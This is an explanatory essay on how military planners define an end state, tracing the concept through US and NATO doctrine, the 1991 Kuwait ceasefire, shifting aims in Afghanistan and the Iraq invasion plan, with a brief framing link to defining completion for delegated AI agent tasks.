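# The desired end state: how military planners define when a campaign is over, why the definition failed in Iraq and Afghanistan, and what follows for delegated AI tasks

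## What an end state is and how planners derive one

In military planning, an end state is the set of conditions that should hold when an operation or campaign is over, such as who governs, where the troops are, and what the opponent can no longer do. Planners write it down before the fighting starts, partly so that a head of government and a battalion commander work towards the same outcome, and partly so that somebody can tell when to stop. The term came into American military manuals around 1990. It got a bad reputation from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which dragged on for years while the conditions for leaving changed or were not met. People who delegate long tasks to AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions until something ends the loop, also have to state in advance what "done" means.

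### The terms and how they fit together

Suppose a hostile government has mined a busy strait, and an alliance sends a fleet to reopen it. The alliance's leaders want trade to flow again. Their end state might be that merchant ships use the strait without naval escort and that the coastal states can keep it open by themselves.

An objective is a clearly defined, attainable goal that contributes to the end state. One objective for the strait would be that the hostile navy can no longer lay mines. An effect is a change in people's behaviour or in the physical state of something that results from one or more actions. For example, the minelayers stay in harbour, or shipping companies start sending vessels through again. A task is a job that a commander gives to a particular unit, such as sweeping a channel or watching a port. Planners count on tasks to produce effects, effects to combine to achieve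 objectives, and the objectives together to bring about the end state.

The U.S. Army War College's *Campaign Planning Handbook* (2020), a textbook for senior officers, diagrams these same four levels. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) adds a fifth, the "decisive condition", between effects and objectives. A decisive condition is a combination of circumstances, or a single key event, that gives a commander a marked advantage or contributes materially to an objective. An example would be a swept channel wide enough for tankers.

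Planners design an operation by working down this chain, and commanders carry it out by working back up. Each step up relies on a guess that one result will cause the next. The fleet can sweep every mine, but if insurers still refuse to cover the voyage, the ships will stay away and the end state will be no nearer, even though the navy has finished all its tasks. Much of the trouble with end states arises because a staff can count finished tasks far more easily than it can tell whether the condition at the top of the chain holds.

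Termination criteria are the conditions that political leaders approve for ending military operations. For the strait, they might be sixty days without a mine strike and a local coastguard squadron able to patrol alone. Transition is the handover of responsibility from the military to civilian bodies or a host government. In the strait, the fleet would hand over to that coastguard.

### The American and the NATO definitions

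Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on how the US armed services plan together, defines a *military* end state as the set of conditions that marks the achievement of all military objectives. Normally this is the point after which the President no longer needs force as the primary means of reaching whatever national aims remain. The latest public edition dates from December 2020. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publications Planning Series* web page showed no newer one in August 2026, although only holders of a Defense Department access card can see the full catalogue.

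NATO defines the end state at a higher level, as a "political-strategic statement of conditions" that describes an acceptable concluding situation. That situation should be favourable, "self-regulating" and enough to satisfy the overall political objective. NATO also wants the statement to be understandable and achievable, since it supplies the ultimate criteria for ending the alliance's activities in a crisis region. Political leaders should settle it well before they commit forces.

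In the strait, an American commander could reach the military end state once the mines were gone and the minelayers sunk, even if a few warships stayed on while diplomats negotiated a treaty. Under NATO's definition, the alliance would still be short of the end state because the coastal states could not yet keep the strait open without help. A general can reach the American end state by force, but may do so before the political aim is met. NATO's end state includes the political outcome, which soldiers cannot deliver alone, so NATO divides its strategic objectives into military ones and others that belong to diplomacy, information and economic policy. Under both definitions, troops may remain in a supporting role after the end state is reached.

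"Self-regulating" is the most demanding word in either text, and NATO gives no measure for it. A situation regulates itself if it holds after outsiders stop supporting it. Nobody can observe that directly while the outsiders are still there, so commanders have to estimate it from signs such as how well local forces fight with foreign help. They can't properly test the estimate until that help ends.

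Neither definition is strictly binding. According to the home page of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, doctrine is "official advice" and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. NATO also treats its doctrine as descriptive and keeps its prescriptive rules in a separate planning policy. A government can still go to war without an end state, as the United States did in 1991.

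### From political aim to stopping condition

Deriving an end state starts with politicians. In NATO, the end state and the strategic objectives would normally come from the North Atlantic Council, where all member governments are represented. In the United States, the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs give what planners call strategic direction. According to the joint manual, as reproduced by the U.S. Army War College, this direction "ideally" identifies a military objective or end state, along with planning assumptions and restrictions.

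*The Way Ahead for Joint Operations and Planning Doctrine* (Rowlett, Young and colleagues, 2015), written from inside the Joint Staff, explains why planners may not get the decisions they need. Planners cannot do detailed analysis without decisions on timing, force levels and allied support, but national leaders want to consider a wide range of options and hesitate to commit to one approach before a crisis arrives. The staff may therefore have to start with broad guidance, propose an end state of its own and take it back to the political leaders for correction.

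Once there is an aim, planners turn it into objectives. NATO's strategic-level planners study the main actors in the conflict and work out which conditions are essential to the end state. The strategic objectives then go into the Council's planning directive. NATO expects planners to repeat this process, checking each time that the objectives balance with the ways and means available. If the available forces cannot achieve an objective, either the objective or the forces must change.

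The operational commander and a planning group then set objectives for the joint force (army, navy and air force together) and reason backwards from each one. They work out what must be true for the objective to hold, whose behaviour or which physical conditions must change, and which actions would bring about that change, in what order. Planners rely heavily on the idea of a centre of gravity, the main source of power that gives an actor its strength, freedom of action or will to fight. If they can identify the opponent's centre of gravity, they can look for weak points in what sustains it and choose actions against those.

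The staff sets termination criteria when it writes the full operation plan, and in the United States the President or the Secretary of Defense approves them. *Planning and End State* (Schaill, 1998), a monograph by an army major at the US Army's staff college, describes two duties that the joint manuals of the 1990s gave regional commanders. They had to brief their campaign plans to the President and the Secretary and win approval before carrying them out. They also had to advise political leaders on which military objectives would support a lasting end to the conflict. Approving the criteria makes them a political commitment, so a general who reports success and a president who accepts the report are judging by the same criteria.

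An end state can change after it is approved. NATO expects commanders to keep checking whether the original end state and termination criteria are still valid and attainable, and warns that a change in political objectives always means adjusting the plan or writing a new one. The commander can tell political leaders that a condition has become unreachable, but they decide whether to drop it or accept something less, because they set it.

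Transition comes last, but planners have to think about it from the start. NATO counts stabilisation and reconstruction as part of the process, which may continue well after the fighting ends, and describes the handover of security to local forces as a progressive transfer of functions. A lasting settlement usually also needs both sides to accept its terms. NATO lists four ways an operation can terminate: transition, termination by NATO for local reasons, termination by NATO for strategic reasons, and termination by the host nation. A host government that tells foreign troops to leave ends their operation even if the planned conditions have not been met.

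### How the idea entered American planning

After the Vietnam War, support grew in Washington for requiring that force have a stated purpose and that there be a way of knowing whether force could serve it. The best-known version of this demand came from Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Defense. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine*, he was already telling senators in January 1981 that the country should not go to war unless vital national interests were at stake. A new example of force used without a clear purpose came on 23 October 1983, when a suicide truck bomber in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen. They were there on what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weinberger's Six Tests* (2004) calls an "ill-defined peacekeeping mission".

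Weinberger's speech *The Uses of Military Power* (1984) proposed six tests for sending American forces into combat abroad. The engagement must be vital to the interests of the United States or its allies. The country must commit its forces wholeheartedly and with the clear intention of winning. It must have clearly defined political and military objectives and know precisely how its forces can accomplish them. It must keep reassessing whether the size and make-up of the force still fit the objectives. There must be reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress. Combat must be a last resort. Weinberger's warning throughout was Vietnam, where he said the government had asked its troops "not to win, but just to be there".

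Weinberger's six tests give little guidance on when to stop fighting. He presented them as cautions to weigh before committing forces. The demand for continual reassessment comes closest to an exit rule, because leaders must keep asking whether the national interest still requires fighting, and if it does not, "we should not be in combat". Yet Weinberger also promised the troops support for as long as it takes to win, and the speech gives no method for recognising that they have won, so a commander could pass all six tests at the start of a war without knowing what conditions should end it.

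Military manuals offered little guidance on end states before the Gulf War. In January 1990 the Joint Staff issued a test version of Joint Publication 3-0, its operations manual, with advice to commanders to define the end state carefully and in line with guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. Schaill reports that few officers saw it before the war. The Army's main fighting manual, published in 1986, did not mention end states. The Marine Corps had a few paragraphs on them, including the observation, which still holds, that an end state is much harder to define in a limited war than in a war for unconditional surrender.

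The concept spread quickly after the Gulf War. According to Rowlett and colleagues, General Colin Powell, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, approved the first official version of Joint Publication 3-0 in 1993. By the middle of the decade, the Joint Chiefs defined an end state as the conditions needed to resolve a crisis and move from mainly military means to other instruments of national power. They also told commanders to plan for a truce between the end of the fighting and a negotiated peace. The first Joint Publication 5-0, of April 1995, made a clearly defined end state part of every campaign plan. The Army's draft manual of the late 1990s described the military end state as the point where force is no longer the principal means of reaching the strategic goals, and the 2020 definition uses much the same wording. Townsend's *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* (2017) traces the manual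 through its later editions up to the 2017 rewrite, which built planning around continuous campaigns. The standing plans for these campaigns have objectives instead of an end state.

### Kuwait, 1991

The Gulf War shows how this derivation works and also where it stopped. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and six days later President George H. W. Bush announced four aims. On 15 January 1991, just before the air campaign began, he signed them into a secret order, the White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991). American forces were to bring about the immediate, complete and unconditional withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait, restore Kuwait's legitimate government, protect the lives of American citizens abroad, and promote the security and stability of the Persian Gulf.

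An observer could check whether Iraqi troops had left Kuwait and whether the Kuwaiti government was back. Protecting Americans, when Bush first announced it, mainly meant getting hostages out of Iraqi hands. Promoting security and stability had no clear endpoint, because no amount of stability would show that the task was finished.

US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East under General Norman Schwarzkopf, had to turn these aims into military conditions. The work fell mainly to a small planning team that arrived in September 1990. According to Schaill, the team started from Bush's announced aims and had to deduce much of the rest, because no single document listed the political and military objectives together. With one army corps available, the planners concluded that they could do no more than push Iraq out of Kuwait. They planned to cut the Iraqi supply lines, seize the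 high ground north of Kuwait City and let the Iraqis try to retake it.

In October Schwarzkopf had his staff plan for a second corps, and the objectives grew. He had identified three centres of gravity for the Iraqi forces: their logistics, their command system and the Republican Guard, the heaviest and most mobile part of the army. The planners came to think that the region's future stability depended on what happened to the Guard, which gave the vague fourth aim a military condition. On 14 November Schwarzkopf told the commanders that surrounding or damaging the Guard would not be enough and that they had to destroy it as an effective fighting force.

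In an earlier phase of the plan, air power was to cut the effectiveness of the Iraqi army in the field to half or less, which the staff would measure by major weapons destroyed. The planners set no such measure for the condition concerning the Guard, on which the political aim depended. They also assumed that political pressure would not interrupt the operation before it was complete.

Schwarzkopf sent Powell a proposed list of campaign objectives on 18 November, which by Schwarzkopf's account "disappeared without a trace". The directive that Bush signed in January nonetheless has much in common with it. Its military tasks include defending Saudi Arabia, preventing missile launches against neighbouring states, destroying Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and its command and control, and eliminating the Republican Guard as an effective fighting force. The directive omits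 one item from Schwarzkopf's list, the occupation of southeastern Iraq until the coalition had achieved its strategic objectives. Holding that ground on purpose might have given the coalition something to bargain with afterwards.

The directive also contains a stopping rule, under which military operations would end only when the President had determined that the four aims were met. The military tasks, including the destruction of the Guard, are not part of the rule. Bush could therefore stop with the Guard intact if he judged the region secure, or carry on after the Guard's destruction if he did not. The White House set one condition for widening the war. Replacing the Iraqi leadership would become an explicit objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorist acts against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops did set fire to hundreds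 of Kuwaiti oil wells, but Bush never ordered the army on to Baghdad, a step that the United Nations had not authorised and that Arab members of the coalition would probably have refused to support.

The ground attack began on 24 February and went much faster than planned. On 26 February the Iraqi government announced that its troops would withdraw. The next day Arab units of the coalition entered Kuwait City. Reporters broadcast interviews with pilots who had just bombed Iraqi columns on the road north, soon known as the "Highway of Death". Powell warned Schwarzkopf that talk of a ceasefire was growing in Washington. Lieutenant General John Yeosock, who commanded the American army units, wanted one more day to finish the Guard, and Schwarzkopf passed the request on. But that evening Schwarzkopf told the press that the escape routes were closed and, in answer to a question, that the coalition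 had met its objectives. When Powell relayed the situation, Bush asked why they should not stop at once.

Nobody at the top objected to the ceasefire. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia feared that a shattered Iraq would fall into civil war, Bush's advisers worried about world opinion, and no one wanted more coalition casualties. The exact hour had less to do with the battlefield. Schwarzkopf had remarked that a five-day ground war had a "good ring", according to Kurdistan 24's *Pulling Punches*, a retrospective on the ceasefire, and Bush and his aides settled on 100 hours. Field commanders had orders to cease fire at 5 a.m. on 28 February, but at 5 they learned that they had until 8. Bush at first wanted the Iraqis to abandon their heavy equipment, but he dropped the demand when Central Command pointed out that they might start fighting again rather than walk home.

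According to CIA documents released after the war, about half of the Guard's equipment was still in the area at the ceasefire, and it moved north over the following weeks. Bush's decision to stop satisfied the directive's test, since he had determined that the aims were met and the Secretary of Defense and Powell agreed. But the army stopped about a day too early to complete the military task that planners had derived from the aim of stability. Schaill found that the question of a military end state had been raised at least twice before the ground attack, by a corps commander and by the Secretary of Defense, and that nobody had settled it.

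The lack of preparation showed again on 3 March, when Schwarzkopf met Iraqi generals at Safwan, near the Kuwaiti border, to agree the terms of the ceasefire. Schwarzkopf had not expected to attend and said he would "just wing it". The two sides dealt with prisoners and the separation of their forces. Towards the end, an Iraqi general asked for permission to fly helicopters. According to Kurdistan 24's *'Surrender' at Safwan*, he said officials needed them because the war had destroyed roads and bridges. Iraq then used its helicopters against rebels, and Saddam Hussein's surviving ground forces crushed uprisings among the Shiites in the south and the Kurds in the north. More than 600 people remained missing until 2004, when the remains of about half were found.

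Planning for the transition in Kuwait itself went better, largely by luck. An army reservist who worked at the State Department saw that somebody would have to rebuild the country and helped set up a task force for it. Its plan covered only reconstruction, and nobody connected it to Central Command's operations or to the question of what should follow the war inside Iraq.

Schaill concludes that the missing end state contributed to an early ceasefire, and that Bush might have kept going if his commanders had given him a clearer picture. That is plausible. If the planners had defined the Guard's destruction as a percentage of its tanks and guns, Yeosock's request for another day would have included a figure, and Schwarzkopf would have found it harder to tell the press that the job was done. But reports from the fast-moving battlefield were poor, and a bad count might also have misled Bush.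 Schaill also thinks the timing of the ceasefire was reasonable, given that Bush had decided against removing Saddam.

A tank count would not have settled the harder question of how strong Iraq should be. Bush's administration wanted Iraq too weak to threaten Kuwait and Saudi Arabia but strong enough to stand up to Iran and Syria, and the four aims don't indicate where between those limits it should end up. By early 1998 Saddam was defying United Nations arms inspectors, and the United States had sent most of an infantry division, two aircraft carrier groups and more than 300 aircraft back to the Gulf.

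## Vague and shifting ends in Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States ended its ground campaign in Kuwait after a hundred hours, possibly a day too early, but it fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, and its own officials could not agree on what finishing would look like. An end state is useless as a stopping rule if nobody can tell whether it has been reached, or if leaders replace it before anyone reaches it, and both happened in Afghanistan.

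Much of the public evidence comes from *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a study by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). Congress created SIGAR in 2008 to track the money spent on rebuilding the country. Its staff had interviewed more than 760 policymakers, diplomats, officers and aid workers by the time they published the study in August 2021, the month the Afghan government fell. By then the United States had spent $145 billion on reconstruction and $837 billion on fighting. The war had killed 2,443 American and 1,144 allied troops, at least 66,000 Afghan troops and more than 48,000 Afghan civilians.

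### The aims in order

The campaign began with a narrow purpose. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), the US government aimed to disrupt and dismantle al-Qaeda, the network behind the attacks, and to keep Afghanistan from becoming a haven for terrorists. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. In October President George W. Bush sent in aircraft and special forces, and with the help of Afghan militias they drove the Taliban from power by the end of the year. In December a conference in Bonn, to which the Taliban were not invited, agreed on an interim government. According to the *Second Interim Report* (2025) of the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress created in 2021 to study the whole war, American leaders still had not settled how the campaign should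 end, who the enemy was or how far the mission extended.

On 28 March 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, told a television interviewer that the Taliban and al-Qaeda were "gone". If their removal was the end state, the war had lasted less than six months. But according to The Washington Post, Bush kept a small force in the country indefinitely to hunt for suspected terrorists.

The aim of building a new government dates from the same spring. In April 2002 Bush called for a Marshall Plan for Afghanistan, named after the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe in the 1940s. In December Congress passed the Afghanistan Freedom Support Act, which called for a government that was "broad-based, multi-ethnic, gender-sensitive, and fully representative". But in January the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which runs American foreign aid, had drafted a plan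 to help rebuild the country for only $1.8 billion over ten years. A former State Department official told SIGAR that until 2004 the policy was to avoid anything that "smacks of nation building". For the first few years, American spending reflected a much smaller aim than the speeches and laws did.

Defeating the Taliban became an aim again in about 2003. On 1 May of that year Rumsfeld announced in Kabul that major combat was over, but remnants of the old regime were starting a campaign of attacks. Attacks rose from 372 in 2002 to 12,333 in 2008. American officials had counted the Taliban as beaten, but they now worried that al-Qaeda would get its haven back unless they kept weakening the Taliban.

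In the same period, Washington began to build an Afghan army and police force to keep terrorists out after the Americans left. According to the Afghanistan War Commission, the approach had shifted by late 2005 from a "light footprint" to "accelerating success", which meant expanding those forces quickly so that the United States could eventually withdraw. Congress went on to appropriate nearly $90 billion for them.

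When Barack Obama took office in 2009, he declared that the goal was to disrupt, dismantle and eventually defeat al-Qaeda. The strategy he approved was much broader. In August a classified assessment by General Stanley McChrystal, the allied commander, called for a counterinsurgency campaign, in which troops protect the population and try to win its support for the government. Under the Army's manual, the primary objective of any such campaign was to foster effective governance by a legitimate government. In December Obama announced 30,000 more troops. He hoped this "surge" would stabilise the Afghan government and push the Taliban back far enough to make other options possible, such as a political deal.

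After that the aims narrowed. American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, which achieved a central part of the original objective but did not shorten the war. In 2012 Obama said the defeat of al-Qaeda was within reach and that the mission would soon be limited to counterterrorism and training Afghan forces. Under Donald Trump the "ultimate objective" became a political settlement with the Taliban, and in the Doha agreement of February 2020 the United States promised to leave in return for Taliban assurances about terrorism. Joe Biden completed the withdrawal in 2021, after the Taliban had retaken Kabul. His administration argued that it could deal with any remaining terrorists from outside the country, an aim close to the one Bush had started with.

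### Why each aim produced another

According to SIGAR, officials expected each goal they accomplished to bring the United States closer to being able to leave, so they did not think they were adding to the war.

Suppose al-Qaeda's fighters have left Afghanistan. They can come back if the Taliban let them, so the Taliban must stay out of power. The Taliban have some popular support in the south and east, so the government must win those people over. To do that, it has to provide security, courts, schools, roads and electricity, which requires trained soldiers and honest officials. According to SIGAR, officials in those years reasoned similarly that if Afghans saw their government as capable and legitimate, they would stop supporting the Taliban, and al-Qaeda would have less chance of returning.

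Stephen Hadley, one of Bush's national security advisers, told SIGAR that the administration had at first ruled out nation building and then concluded that nothing else would keep al-Qaeda away. Officials later found that corruption in the government they were supporting was driving Afghans towards the Taliban. Ryan Crocker, who twice led the American embassy in Kabul, called corruption the ultimate point of failure, ahead of the insurgency. Prosecuting or removing the worst offenders would have meant "dismantling major pillars of support for the government itself". The strategy had at first targeted one terrorist network, but it expanded to target tens of thousands of insurgents and then part of the Afghan government.

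Some of these requirements were circular. Officials wanted a stable economy to draw fighters away from the battlefield. The economy depended on farming, and farmers needed better roads to sell their goods. Crews could not build the roads without security, which the economy was supposed to provide.

Each aim after the first was meant to make an earlier one last or, in NATO's terms, to make the situation "self-regulating". For any condition that outsiders create, a planner can ask what would keep it in place once they leave, and the answer will usually be another condition. The list stops growing only when political leaders accept some risk that the result will not hold. Richard Boucher, the State Department's senior diplomat for the region from 2006 to 2009, thought they should have accepted that risk much earlier. "We have to say good enough is good enough," he told SIGAR's interviewers in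 2015.

Strategic reviews in 2003, 2006, 2008 and 2009 gave American officials a chance to reconsider the objective, but each time they concluded that the effort needed more time and resources. They kept changing the forces to fit the objective because they saw the bigger mission as a necessary response to worsening security, and because it was easier to add money and troops than to cut the objective.

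Staff turnover made this easier. The British writer Rory Stewart noticed that each new general between 2002 and 2011 described the situation he inherited as dismal, blamed his predecessor's resources or strategy, and promised a decisive year. Most Americans in Afghanistan rotated out before they could see their plans through. SIGAR concluded that the reconstruction could be described as 20 one-year efforts.

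### Goals that worked against each other

In the strategy chapter of its 2021 study, SIGAR separates ends (the goals or end states), ways (the sequence of actions meant to achieve them) and means (the resources). It found problems with who was responsible for the strategy, with the ends themselves, and with how the ends, ways and means fitted together.

The National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and military policy, focused mostly on the ends and left the ways and means largely to the departments. The State Department was supposed to lead the reconstruction, but none of the people SIGAR interviewed thought it could. One senior official recalled asking Richard Holbrooke, the State Department's special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, how he would carry out the 2009 strategy, and receiving twenty papers, one of them solely about pomegranates. The Defense Department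 had the planners, so it filled the gap, although much of the work was political. In Kuwait, a small military staff had turned most of George H. W. Bush's aims into tasks for troops. In Afghanistan, the aims included clean elections and a working court system, and no department could both plan for these and carry out the plan.

SIGAR also lists eight pairs of conflicting goals. In the clearest, officials tried to root out corruption while injecting billions of dollars into the economy to jump-start it. From 2009 the Defense Department treated money as a "weapons system", and superiors often judged commanders by how much of their emergency fund they had spent. A USAID official summed up the strategy as "money expended equals success". In 2010 Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, nearly collapsed. It had lent hundreds of millions of dollars to fictitious companies for the benefit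 of politically connected shareholders, and two of the main beneficiaries were brothers of the president and the vice president. Investigators put the theft at about $982 million. American money for the salaries of Afghan soldiers and police regularly moved through the bank, which helped to hide its shrinking reserves.

Officials also wanted to end the impunity of powerful Afghans while relying on some of them to keep order. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, received millions of American dollars although he was widely accused of killings and torture. Gul Agha Sherzai, the province's governor, told coalition troops that people he wanted to get rid of were Taliban. The British general Nick Carter said of the result, "We drove people into the arms of the insurgency."

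The Afghan army was meant to have an advantage over the Taliban, but also to use only equipment and skills it could maintain alone. The Americans modeled it on their own forces, and it came to depend on American support and lost morale when that support ended. Donors wanted Afghan officials to learn to manage public money, but they also wanted to prevent theft. They sent most aid around the government, so its officials got little practice running what they would inherit. The United States wanted credible elections but also wanted to respect Afghan sovereignty. After the disputed presidential vote of 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry brokered a deal that gave the runner-up a post with no basis in the Afghan constitution.

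The other pairs were quick progress on security versus the slow training of officials, suppressing the opium poppy versus protecting the farmers who made a living from it, and women's independence versus deference to local custom. SIGAR acknowledges that each pair may have had a workable middle ground. Officials seldom found it and more often swung from one extreme to the other, because they could not plan more than a year ahead.

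When progress on one condition of an end state sets back another, a campaign can meet each condition in turn without ever meeting them all at once. Planners can deal with this by ranking the conditions, so that a commander in Kandahar knows whether an honest police force matters more than a quiet province. In practice, commanders usually chose the quiet province, which was reasonable for someone on a short tour but damaged the legitimacy that the long-term plan depended on.

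The means were also far too small at the start. Bush's officials wanted to avoid another costly peacekeeping mission like the one under way in Bosnia since its war ended in 1995. Afghanistan had more than five times Bosnia's population and no peace settlement, but Bosnia had had 19 times as many international troops per head. More money later did not solve the problem, and SIGAR found that by the time of the surge there was more than Afghanistan could absorb or American agencies could oversee.

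### How officials described the goal

SIGAR's reports left out the harshest criticism from its interviews and the names of more than 90 percent of the people it interviewed. After a three-year legal battle, The Washington Post obtained notes and transcripts from more than 400 of the interviews and published them in December 2019 as the Afghanistan Papers.

Dan McNeill, who commanded in Afghanistan in 2002 and again from 2007, said that before his second tour he had tried to get someone to tell him what winning meant, "and nobody could". He said some people were thinking of Jeffersonian democracy. An American official who had worked as a liaison to NATO asked, "What are our objectives? Nation-building? Women's rights?" A former member of the National Security Council staff recalled that, in the years when Iraq took priority, the instruction was "not to win, it was to not lose".

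Even when officials used the same word, they could mean different things. Obama's administration spoke publicly of "reconciliation" between the Afghan government and the insurgents. Barnett Rubin, an academic who advised the State Department, said that some of his colleagues took this to mean, "We'll be nice to people who surrender." Reconciliation in that sense would have required a military victory, while Rubin was hoping for a negotiation.

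Most of these accounts were given in hindsight between 2014 and 2017, when the war was going badly, and many of the people interviewed had a reason to blame their superiors for the confusion. SIGAR's own reports draw partly on the same interviews, so they are not independent confirmation. Documents from the time are better evidence. In 2009 the official mission of American and NATO forces was to "reduce" the insurgency's capability and will, "support" the growth of the Afghan forces and "facilitate" improvements in government and the economy. The aim was to provide a secure environment for "sustainable stability that is observable to the population".

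Each of those verbs names an activity with no defined end. A commander can reduce an insurgency every year for twenty years without eliminating it. The final phrase does describe a condition, but it does not specify how much stability is enough, how long it must last to count as sustainable, or which part of the population has to notice it. The statement indicated what kind of work to do but gave commanders no basis for reporting that it was complete.

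An unnamed NATO official who worked on McChrystal's assessment said that its first draft left out al-Qaeda because the group no longer seemed to be a problem in Afghanistan. The drafters added al-Qaeda to the second version because it was the whole reason for being there. If the official remembered correctly, the planners designed the campaign around the later aims and then added back the original one.

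Every administration stated ends, developed ways and allocated means, so SIGAR rejects the common complaint that there was no strategy. It thinks the complaint really reflects how badly the three fitted together. That is fair, but a government with a stated strategy can still leave its own people unsure of the goal. Biden, then vice president, came back from Afghanistan in 2009 and told Obama that ten Americans there would give ten different answers about what they were trying to accomplish.

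### Whether the aims changed for good reasons

Planners are supposed to revise an end state when circumstances change, and circumstances in Afghanistan did change. The Taliban came back, and an American government that ignored thousands of attacks a year on its allies would have been hard to defend. One can also argue that the end state hardly changed and only the supporting objectives multiplied, as they should when a plan meets resistance. SIGAR writes that the war went on "not because its core objectives were changing" but because officials came to think that even the narrow mission required rebuilding institutions. The Afghanistan War Commission identifies one overarching objective that guided all four presidents, preventing another attack on the American homeland. It also counts the absence of another attack like that of 2001 among the achievements of the period.

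This defence is strongest for the return to fighting the Taliban after 2003. It is weaker for the aim of building a democratic state, which was not a response to the insurgency. Bush's Marshall Plan speech and the Act of Congress both came in 2002, when the insurgency had barely begun and Washington thought the Taliban were finished. Hadley's argument does explain why leaders later put so much money behind that aim.

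The United States also helped create the threat it was responding to. Taliban figures tried early on to reconcile, and the Americans rejected these attempts although the new government in Kabul was interested. Ronald Neumann, the American ambassador from 2005 to 2007, defended this decision in an interview for SIGAR's final report. He said that anyone calling it a mistake must show that people could reasonably have known better and that another course was politically possible. In 2002 the war looked won, and few would have seen a reason to make room for a defeated army. Neumann is only partly right on the first point, because Kabul's interest was known at the time and Rubin, then advising the United Nations, thought that key Taliban leaders were willing to give the new system a chance. His second point is stronger, because a president who brought the Taliban into an Afghan government so soon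 after September 2001 would have found it very hard to explain this to American voters.

Some officials accept the aims but blame the failure on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Douglas Lute, who coordinated Afghanistan policy at the White House from 2007 to 2013, said that scarce units and drones always went to Iraq first. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, doubts that more attention would have helped, because the Americans already there were doing harm. SIGAR's conclusion is closer to Clark's view. The agency warns future policymakers against assuming that better technique can make up for "fundamental flaws in a mission's premise". Several former officials told SIGAR that they had stopped expecting success long before the end. William Wood, the ambassador from 2007 to 2009, said he had felt even in his early days that "we were kidding ourselves".

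If the aims had been changed deliberately, someone should have asked each time whether the new aim was worth what it would take and how the war would end under it. Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to NATO in the early years of the war, could not remember anyone doing so after 2003 or 2004. He told SIGAR's interviewers that the government should have decided either to stay for ten to twenty years or to end the engagement, and he blamed himself for not pressing the question. His memory fits the four reviews, which all ended in requests for more.

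The Afghanistan War Commission asks why the United States had invested so much in the Afghan state if, after withdrawing in 2021, it could guard against terrorism from outside the country. That may have become possible only after years of pressure had worn al-Qaeda down, but a remote campaign would have been worth considering seriously by 2009, when the planners thought al-Qaeda was no longer a problem, or after bin Laden's death in 2011.

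The Afghanistan War Commission has not yet decided whether American strategy evolved with events or drifted for lack of clarity, and it describes its published themes as areas for further study. Its co-chair Shamila Chaudhary told reporters in June 2025 that there was no verdict, but that people across the different agencies tended to agree that the United States had been "far too ambitious in a place that required less" (Military Times, *Afghanistan War Commission hears from vets as it tackles troop surge*, 2025).

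The Afghanistan War Commission's staff had held 381 formal interviews with 307 people by the end of July 2026. In its third interim report, the commission welcomed new White House records from all four presidencies, including some on Obama's deliberations before the surge (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026). It was still waiting for records on the strategic reviews of 2006 and 2009. Those records could show whether any participant proposed a smaller aim. The final report is due in August 2027.

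## Iraq: conditions the military could not bring about

American leaders mostly settled what they wanted in Iraq, which they could not do in Afghanistan. Central Command wrote an end state before the invasion of March 2003, and in 2008 the Pentagon was still reporting to Congress on a similar goal. But most of the conditions in that end state depended on what Iraqis and their neighbours did.

An army controls a condition if it can bring it about by its own actions, even against resistance, as when it takes a defended city. Other people control a condition if it holds only while they cooperate. For example, insurers can refuse to cover ships in a mined strait, and police officers can decide not to go to work. The line is not always sharp, because soldiers can frighten, pay or persuade people into cooperating. But this is expensive to keep up for years, and it stops when the soldiers leave.

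### The end state in the invasion plan

Bush's immediate aim in 2003 was to remove Saddam Hussein's regime and its ability to use weapons of mass destruction or pass them to terrorists. He also promised to help Iraqis build a country that was "prosperous and free". According to *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a report for Congress by Dale (2008), Central Command's goal was a "stable Iraq, with its territorial integrity intact and a broad-based government" that would give up weapons of mass destruction, stop supporting terrorism and no longer threaten its neighbours. Dale had been political adviser to an army corps commander during the invasion and interviewed many of the planners.

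Some of Central Command's military objectives were things that soldiers do, such as overthrowing the regime, destroying weapons sites and detaining war criminals. Others were to support a new, broad-based government and to help set the conditions for long-term stability in the region.

In the American plan for Iraq, Phase III was the main fighting and Phase IV was everything after it. The Iraq Inquiry's *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, January to March 2003*, part of Britain's official report on the war, reproduces the American end states for three stages of Phase IV. Phase IVa would end with an interim administration, civil order, repairs under way and civilian agencies delivering aid. By the end of Phase IVb, responsibility for security would be passing to Iraqi institutions and the rule of law would be fully established. Phase IVc would end with "a durable, secure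 and stable Iraq sustained by Iraqis" under a national government.

By the standards of doctrine, this was good work. The stages followed a sensible order, an observer could have checked many of the conditions, and the last one came close to what NATO means by a "self-regulating" situation. The accompanying forecasts were much weaker. In August 2002 General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, told Bush that the American exit had to depend on effective Iraqi government, not on a timetable, and nobody in the room disagreed. Yet slides from the same month showed only 5,000 American troops remaining in Iraq by December 2006, according to a National Security Archive announcement quoted on Boing Boing (2007).

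### Who would govern and who would keep order

The State Department wanted to build new institutions slowly, with Iraqis only advising at first. Rumsfeld's office wanted to put Iraqis in charge as soon as possible, partly because that might shorten the American stay. Through the autumn of 2002 nobody chose between the two plans.

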